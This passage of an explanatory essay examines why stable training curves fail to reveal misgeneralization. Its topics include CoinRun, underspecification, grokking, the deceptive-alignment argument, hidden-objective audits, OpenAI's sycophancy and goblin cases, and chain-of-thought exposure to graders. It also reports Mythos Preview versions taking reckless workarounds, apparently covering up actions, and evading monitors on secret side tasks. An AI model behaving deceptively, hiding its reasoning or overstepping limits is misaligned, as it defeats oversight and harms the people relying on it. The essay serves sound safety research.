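"Go right" and "go to the end wall" also earn the same reward in training. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The predictions of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, were highest just before the wall and barely changed when a coin was visible. A single run had thus produced two different proxies for the coin, with the agent's movement following "go right" and the critic's predictions following the end wall.

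Such tests need a baseline because an agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin on 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it on 55.50%. The difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran on past coins it had missed.

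When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

On a reward curve, an agent that only runs right would look almost the same as one that always gets the coin. For a rough estimate, suppose the first agent finishes every level and hits a misplaced coin 55% of the time. If 2% of levels have misplaced coins, its average reward is 10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55), or 9.91, compared with 10 for the agent that always gets the coin. If no coins are misplaced, both average 10.

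### How rare the distinguishing cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns this calculation into a theorem. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does substantially worse on the true goal than the best policy for the true goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share after deployment, and $C$ the minimum shortfall that counts as substantial. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

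A policy that follows the proxy loses at most 1 on a distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Real training only gets within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this policy can be an acceptable result of training, even though its average return in deployment falls short of the best by more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.8$, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.8 in deployment.

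The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels. Standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

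Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, meaning the largest gap between its return and the best achievable one. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these levels come up more often until it learns the true goal. The strongest version worked for every positive share they tested, down to 0.001%, but it needed the exact best return for each level. In the most complex world, one version that had to estimate the best return did worse than standard training. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and some way of producing them, because regret can't expose the proxy if training never includes a misplaced coin.

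### What decides between equally rewarded goals

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or are achieved more often. In one of their games, the agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

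The network's preferences among features are hard to guess in advance. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, which fits both "reach yellow things" and "reach lines." When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. By contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes agents that usually favored the shape of their training goal over its color.

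Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes. Most trained in two stages, and for nearly all of these the target object changed between stages. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

Training had never required these agents to rank objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

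$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the others. The agents had fairly coherent preferences that the rewards didn't specify.

The preferences also depended on earlier training. After the second stage, agents still favored features of their first target, even if the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task with the same reward but pursue different things outside that task. Language models are also trained in several stages, but results from small maze agents can't show how strongly early goals persist in language models.

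### Equal scores, different rules

The same problem occurs in supervised learning, where it is called *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. The procedure then picks one more or less arbitrarily.

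Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. A standard model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early data can determine this difference but not the two parameters separately. For instance, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.1 per day. In the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. Both settings fit the early data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which training started.

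Neural networks have many parameters and can differ in ways that a standard test doesn't reveal. D'Amour and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard score barely predicted which models would handle pixelation better, so choosing the model with the best standard score would not have helped. A larger model with more pretraining was more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy also varied much more on some of the distorted images than on the originals.

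In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier added to BERT.

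The results were consistent by the usual standards. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new pairs from the same source. All of them got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which was designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On HANS, the models only had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, so guessing would score 50%.

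| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| Word-overlap pairs where the shortcut is right | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 point |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% | 17 points |
| Added prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Passive sentences where the shortcut is wrong | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

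The models' scores differed by up to 1.2 points on the standard test, but by up to 66 points on sentences that require only basic grammar. Low variation between seeds on the training distribution therefore doesn't show that the runs learned the same rule. However, none of the 100 models mastered the swapped sentences, so they differed mostly in how consistently they applied the shortcut.

The models varied far less on most other parts of HANS, but their agreement doesn't show that they learned the intended objective. All 100 models agreed closely on the passive sentences, and nearly all of their answers were wrong. The CoinRun agents likewise ran to the right regardless of the seed. Disagreement between seeds on an unfamiliar test shows that the training data left something undetermined, but seeds may also agree because every run adopted the same shortcut.

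McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima and the optimizer favors none of them, so small random differences determine where a run ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The models that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and those that failed badly lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, more training on the same data may just move a model deeper into its basin.

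Sometimes the undetermined behavior has social consequences. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 BERT models to judge how similar two sentences are, varying the seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. On the standard test, the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They then checked whether the models treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking," and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

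### Changes beneath a flat loss

The rule that a model uses can also change during a single run while the training loss stays nearly flat. A clear example is *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training data and then, much later, starts to generalize. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around as they would on a 113-hour clock, so 100 plus 50 gives 37.

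A network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers quickly reached 100% accuracy on those pairs while doing badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs).

By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added. It turned each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combined the angles for the two inputs. It then gave each possible answer $c$ a score that was roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

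$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each term is largest at the correct answer. The network used five values of $k$, whose terms reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

A table of memorized answers and the rotation method both fit the training pairs, so the training loss could not show which one the network was using. Nanda and colleagues therefore defined two further measures. *Restricted loss* keeps only the parts of the output that belong to the five key frequencies, and it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* removes those parts and is measured on the training data, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation instead of memory.

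| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The training and test loss curves both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network learned to compute its answers with rotations instead of a memorized table. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, appears to be the main cause of this change. The rotation method needs smaller weights than the memorized table does, so weight decay gradually favors it. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, these networks did not grok.

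The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during the flat period. An engineer who plotted it could have seen that the network was still changing, but not that it was learning to add.

The hidden change in this case was an improvement, but a hidden change can also make a network worse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits that differ in efficiency. Their theory predicted *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing, and experiments confirmed it. Other researchers have induced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes work on a critical amount of training data and notes that grokking also occurs in networks other than transformers.

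It is harder to say how often large models change in this way. Restricted and excluded loss apply to one algorithm in small networks, and Nanda and colleagues could define them only after reverse-engineering the trained network. The measures also could not predict when the test loss would drop.

### Good behavior in the service of another goal

In the most extreme case, a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this *deceptive alignment*. The argument concerns a trained model that searches for actions that serve some learned objective, and it requires three further conditions:

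1. The learned objective concerns what happens in the long run, beyond the current training step.
2. The model has enough information to work out what training rewards, and that training will alter the model if it behaves otherwise.
3. The model predicts that this pressure will eventually end, for instance at deployment.

Under these conditions, complying during training can be the best plan for a model with the wrong objective. Suppose that acting on that objective now would gain 1 unit but lead to an update that removes the objective. Complying gains nothing now but leaves a 10% chance of gaining 100 units after deployment, which is worth 10 units on average.

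A deceptively aligned model would earn the same rewards as one that had learned the intended objective, so its reward curve would look the same. It would also be harder to correct than the CoinRun agent. In CoinRun, the two goals coincided because of how the levels were built, and moving the coin separated them. A deceptively aligned model would itself make its behavior match the intended objective, and it could do so on any new level that it recognized as part of training.

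One objection is that training may favor simpler, more direct objectives. A deceptive model must perform the intended task as well as a model that pursues the intended objective directly, but it must also represent a separate goal, recognize when it is being trained and work out that complying serves that goal. Training might remove this extra computation, as weight decay removed the memorized answers in the grokking experiment. A model might also learn the intended objective before it can reason about its own training, and the rewards would then not push it toward a different one.

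Simplicity doesn't necessarily favor the intended objective. Maier and colleagues point to evidence that deep learning's bias toward simple solutions encourages shortcuts, and running right was apparently easier to learn than finding a coin. If the intended objective is complicated, a simple goal combined with general reasoning about training might require less machinery than a faithful copy of what the developers want. The order of learning can also help or hinder learning the intended objective, because early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents whether or not they matched the later reward. These considerations affect how plausible deceptive alignment is, but they don't establish how likely it is.

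In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective to see whether auditors could find it. They first taught the model about errors in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as a preference for some irrelevant feature of an answer. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors.

This left two possible rules, as with the coin and the right end of the level. The model could have learned only the tricks that training reinforced, or it could have learned to do whatever it had been taught that reward models prefer. In tests, the model also exploited the remaining errors, although training had never reinforced doing so, so it had learned the broader rule.

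Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal representations and searching its training data. Investigators can therefore discover a hidden objective even in a model with a good training record, at least when they have other evidence.

Marks and colleagues planted this objective, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such objectives. It also tested only one model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a similar model for others to study. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models with planted behaviors such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and hidden loyalties. Asking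 these models about the behaviors does not reveal them, so an auditor has to find them in some other way.

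## Faulty training signals in production models

Researchers planted the hidden objectives in those models on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic have also trained commercial models on faulty signals by accident. Both companies have published accounts of what went wrong and how the faults got past their checks. The accounts don't include loss or reward curves, so they can't show that training looked stable while a model was learning the wrong thing.

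### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit at least partly to a reward used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used the reward to train the model in "Nerdy," a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, and it turned out to favor answers with creatures in them.

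OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

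Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Part of the difference came from the personality's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, which called for playful language. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the difference.

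Staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without either word. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

A weak preference in the reward can change a model's habits while barely changing the reward curve. Suppose that outputs without creatures average 0.60 on a style reward, outputs with creatures average 0.65, and the standard deviation within a group is 0.10. GRPO would give the creature outputs an advantage about 0.5 higher than the others, so they would steadily become more common. But if their share grew from 1% to 10%, the mean reward would rise by only 0.0045. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real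 ones. The example is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the habit did not show up through "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric," but outsiders can't check that statement without the curves.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might triple from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update meant for one can change the other.

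Reusing the model's outputs can then carry the habit of mentioning creatures into later training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, some of which a model wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward has made creatures more common in those answers, the fine-tuned model becomes more likely to mention them. Its outputs may then supply the next set of examples.

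The effects of this loop can outlast the faulty reward. Suppose reinforcement learning doubles the share of answers with a certain tic, and each new model starts by imitating the previous one. A share of 0.1% becomes 0.2% in the first model, 0.4% in the second and 0.8% in the third. If each model started from the original 0.1% instead, it would end at 0.2%. Removing the reward after the third model stops the doubling, but a fourth model that imitates the third still starts at 0.8%.

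OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions. The pattern had lasted at least five months after people first clearly noticed it, and each time they found it by reading the model's answers.

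OpenAI's evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but incomplete. The company doesn't describe retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the habit came from it. It also doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the reused outputs on GPT-5.5. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when OpenAI retired the personality, but retiring it also removed the playful prompt, so the drop is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

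### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year earlier, a different reward had contributed to a more serious problem. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards with different weights. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

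The changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested alone. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
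|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Moving 20% of the reward weight to user feedback still leaves the candid answer with a higher total than the flattering one, and so does a second such change tested by itself. Together, the two changes give the flattering answer the higher total. Mean reward could rise smoothly in all three cases, because the optimizer reinforces whichever answer has the higher total.

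OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But the A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they had much the same weakness as the new reward. Users who give flattery a thumbs-up during training are likely to do the same in a test.

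None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B tests had liked the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety evaluations. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the responses of one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

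The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they suggest different levels of understanding of the problem among staff before launch.

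Complaints began right after the release. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Based on these dates, the faulty update was in use for about five days.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. The company released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They do not attribute these cases specifically to the April update, so the number can't measure the harm that update did.

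It remains unclear how much each change contributed. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Its longer account attributes the sycophancy to several changes combined, but calls this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI didn't publish those weights or any training curves with its longer account, so the case is better evidence about evaluations that share a flaw with the training signal than about stable curves.

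### Anthropic's exposed reasoning text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers and monitoring programs can read this *chain of thought* for signs of cheating or other misbehavior. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its problematic reasoning while continuing to misbehave. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes this risk but notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

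Anthropic tries to avoid the risk by keeping the chain of thought out of the reward. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that this separation failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners. A technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved tasks on a graphical computer interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments.

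The error matters only if the chain of thought affects the score. Let $c$ be the chain of thought and $y$ everything else the model does. The reward was supposed to be $R(y)$, but in the affected episodes it could be $R(c, y)$. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total doesn't use $c$, so giving it the reasoning doesn't change the score. A preference model (also called a reward model) might give a lower score to reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Of two attempts that take the same shortcut, the one that doesn't mention it would then score higher. Anthropic confirms that preference models received the reasoning in some cases.

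The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted through the training of at least three models. Anthropic's description of the error omits when it began, how it was discovered and what the training curves looked like. Before training, the company checks its environments for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between prompt and reward, and it fixed many problems this way. It has not measured how effective these checks are.

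Ordinary monitoring would probably not have revealed the error, because a transcript of the model's behavior may not show what the reward code received. Inspecting the reward code's inputs would have been more useful. If 8% of episodes were affected, a random sample of 50 would have had a more than 98% chance of including at least one affected episode.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers some effect plausible. Several tests bear on the question:

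- When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on math problems with a paraphrase, its performance didn't suffer. The model was therefore not storing useful information in some hidden code in the wording, at least in mathematics.
- In SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sees this as a modest but notable increase in the model's control over what its reasoning reveals.
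- In another test, an investigator tried to extract a secret password over a long conversation. Mythos Preview kept the secret less well than Opus 4.6.

The comparisons with Opus 4.6 can't isolate the effect of the error, because the error also affected that model and the two models differ in many other ways. A clean test would need a version of Mythos Preview trained without the exposure.

Reading a model's reasoning has a similar limitation. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that an audit found no clearly deceptive or egregiously unfaithful reasoning. That is reassuring about the reasoning the model wrote down, but if training had taught it to omit incriminating thoughts, what it did write might also look honest.

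Anthropic names other influences that are hard to separate from this one. Mythos Preview first learned to reason by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, and that chain of imitation goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text that resembles its reasoning in answers to users, so training those answers to be more pleasant could change its private reasoning too.

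### How much a small exposure matters

OpenAI made a similar error. In part of the training of several of its models, the language models that graded outputs saw the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI discovered the problem after building a system that scans training runs for this kind of exposure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety research organization Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's evidence for its claim that the damage was probably small.

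OpenAI thought the effect was small, mainly because access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores and because a measure of how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research mostly accepts this argument and estimates that the investigation removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but a small, consistent effect could still matter over a very long training run.

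Redwood gives a hypothetical example in which the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers its score only in those episodes. Since 1.5% of all episodes are affected, this would happen in about 15 of every million. Neither of OpenAI's measurements would necessarily detect it, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire. Its reasoning could otherwise look normal, and developers would lose evidence that something was wrong.

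Whether 15 episodes per million is enough depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. For a rough upper estimate, Redwood assumes that the run used 10 trillion tokens and that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of affected episodes. That would mean the reasoning changed the score in 1.5 billion tokens of training. In OpenAI's experiments, various amounts of such training did not change several properties of a model's reasoning, and nearly all of these experiments showed the grader reasoning in more samples than the released models' training had. But OpenAI did not test whether a model would stop making rare admissions of bad intentions. Redwood puts the chance that something like this happened at around 3%.

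This reassurance applies only partly to Anthropic. The share of exposed episodes was more than five times as large for Mythos Preview as for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic does not mention repeating the training run without the exposure when it describes its error. But the exposure may have had no effect in many of the environments if their graders looked only at results. Redwood Research also thinks other influences, such as imitation of earlier models' reasoning, could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental exposure.

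Critics of Anthropic are at least as concerned about its process as about this particular error. Redwood quotes two researchers who argue that Anthropic's safety assessments will become untrustworthy if it can't be confident that training is going as planned. They expect such errors to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems, and more dangerous as models improve. Anthropic considers the errors it found unlikely to pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but acknowledges that the same rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

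### When reward hacking spreads to other behavior

The goblins spread from one personality to others, and there is evidence that more harmful habits can spread too. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an experiment in which a model learned to reward hack in production coding environments, and this generalized to other misaligned behavior. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training reinforces one narrow fault and the model then misbehaves in ways that training never rewarded.

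Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models and succeeded. But they did not find that small changes to the company's normal training readily produced a model with subtle misbehavior or a consistent harmful goal. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic cautions that its findings may not hold for the much more capable Mythos Preview. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of generalization can happen, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

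As one safeguard, Anthropic uses *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that a particular hack is permissible, to keep any hacking that training rewards from generalizing into broader misbehavior. This can interfere with monitoring. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, the monitor missed one because an inoculation prompt had described it as allowed.

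The monitor caught about 90% of the tested hacks often enough to rate them as severe problems. It was less reliable when a model completed only the part of a task that would be graded or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The monitor also reliably detected datasets already known to cause emergent misalignment, but that doesn't show how well it would detect new ones.

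Mythos Preview illustrates how hard it is to predict what a model will do from the hacks it tries in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company carried out a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to its staff on February 24, 2026. The review was successful, but in use, early versions sometimes took reckless measures to get around obstacles to a task, and in rare cases they appeared to cover up their actions.

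Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking during training, but it was unclear how that would carry over to real use. Employees discovered the most concerning early behavior while using the model for complex work, not through the company's evaluations. Anthropic believes the main cause was accidental misgeneralization, partly because training had not covered such situations, and that rewarded hacks and faulty environments may have contributed.

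In response, Anthropic added environments that penalized actions such as destructive workarounds and unauthorized attempts to gain access. These environments gave no reward for completing the task, since such a reward could have encouraged the model to continue the same behavior more covertly. All the severe incidents Anthropic observed involved model versions from before its most effective training changes. The later improvement suggests the changes helped, but it doesn't show how much of the original behavior came from reward hacking.

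## How much evidence a stable curve provides

Some faults disturb training curves, so a stable curve is some evidence that a run is sound. How much evidence depends on how often flawed runs look stable too. Learning theory has theorems showing that stable algorithms do about as well on new examples as on their training data, but "stable" in these theorems has little to do with the shape of a curve.

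### Algorithmic stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm stable if no single training example has much influence on the result. Suppose the algorithm trains one model on a data set $S$ of $m$ examples, and another on the same data without example $i$. The algorithm has *uniform stability* $\beta$ if, for every $S$ and every $i$,

$$\max_z \big|\ell(A_S, z) - \ell(A_{S\setminus i}, z)\big| \le \beta$$

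Here $A_S$ and $A_{S\setminus i}$ are the two models, and $\ell$ is a model's loss on an example $z$, which may be outside both training sets.

If the examples come independently from one distribution and every loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss on the training data and $R$ is the expected loss on a new example. With 10,000 examples, $M = 1$ and $\beta = 1/m$, we can be 95% confident that the expected loss on new data is at most 0.061 above the training loss.

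Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, show that stochastic gradient descent has a similar property. They replace one of $n$ examples instead of removing it, and they average over the algorithm's random choices. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth, no gradient is longer than $L$ and the step sizes $\alpha_t$ are small enough, then

$$\beta \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

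At each step, the algorithm has a $1/n$ chance of picking the example that differs between the two data sets. That pick can move the two models at most $2\alpha_t L$ further apart, and the other steps don't move them further apart. With $L = 1$, a million examples and a million steps of size 0.01, $\beta$ is at most 0.02, and so is the average gap between training and test loss. Neural network losses aren't convex, and for nonconvex losses Hardt and colleagues need step sizes that shrink over time and get a weaker bound.

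To see what these bounds leave out, let $U$ be the model's expected loss when we judge it by the intended objective. Then

$$U = R_{\text{emp}} + (R - R_{\text{emp}}) + (U - R)$$

The training curve shows $R_{\text{emp}}$, and algorithmic stability limits $R - R_{\text{emp}}$, the gap between training and test values of the same loss on the same distribution. Neither provides information about $U - R$. In the earlier example with labels 2 units too low, a model that reproduces the labels does equally well on new data with the same labeling error, but its true loss is 2. A change of distribution, such as moving the coin in CoinRun, also affects only $U - R$. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is stable with $\beta = 0$, even if that model is bad.

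Algorithmic stability is defined by comparing runs on different data sets, but a training curve comes from one run, so a smooth curve doesn't imply algorithmic stability. The network that learned modular addition had a low training loss while it was still memorizing, but it did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. Removing a memorized pair from its training data would presumably have changed its answer to that pair.

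An algorithmically stable method can also produce a rough curve. The theorem covers updates based on one example at a time, and the losses on those examples may jump from step to step. It still holds when different seeds produce different models. In the convex case the bound grows with every step, so training until the curve is flat weakens the guarantee.

The two kinds of stability share some causes. Hardt and colleagues show that gradient clipping and weight decay improve their bounds, and engineers use both to keep training stable. Their results are a good reason to use settings that stabilize training, provided the loss measures the right thing.

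### Loss as a predictor of task performance

Pre-training provides better evidence for trusting a curve, but that evidence is about how low the loss gets, not how smoothly it falls. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text and machine-written paraphrases. When they plotted performance on standard tasks against validation loss (the loss on documents held back from training), runs of every size and type fell on a single curve.

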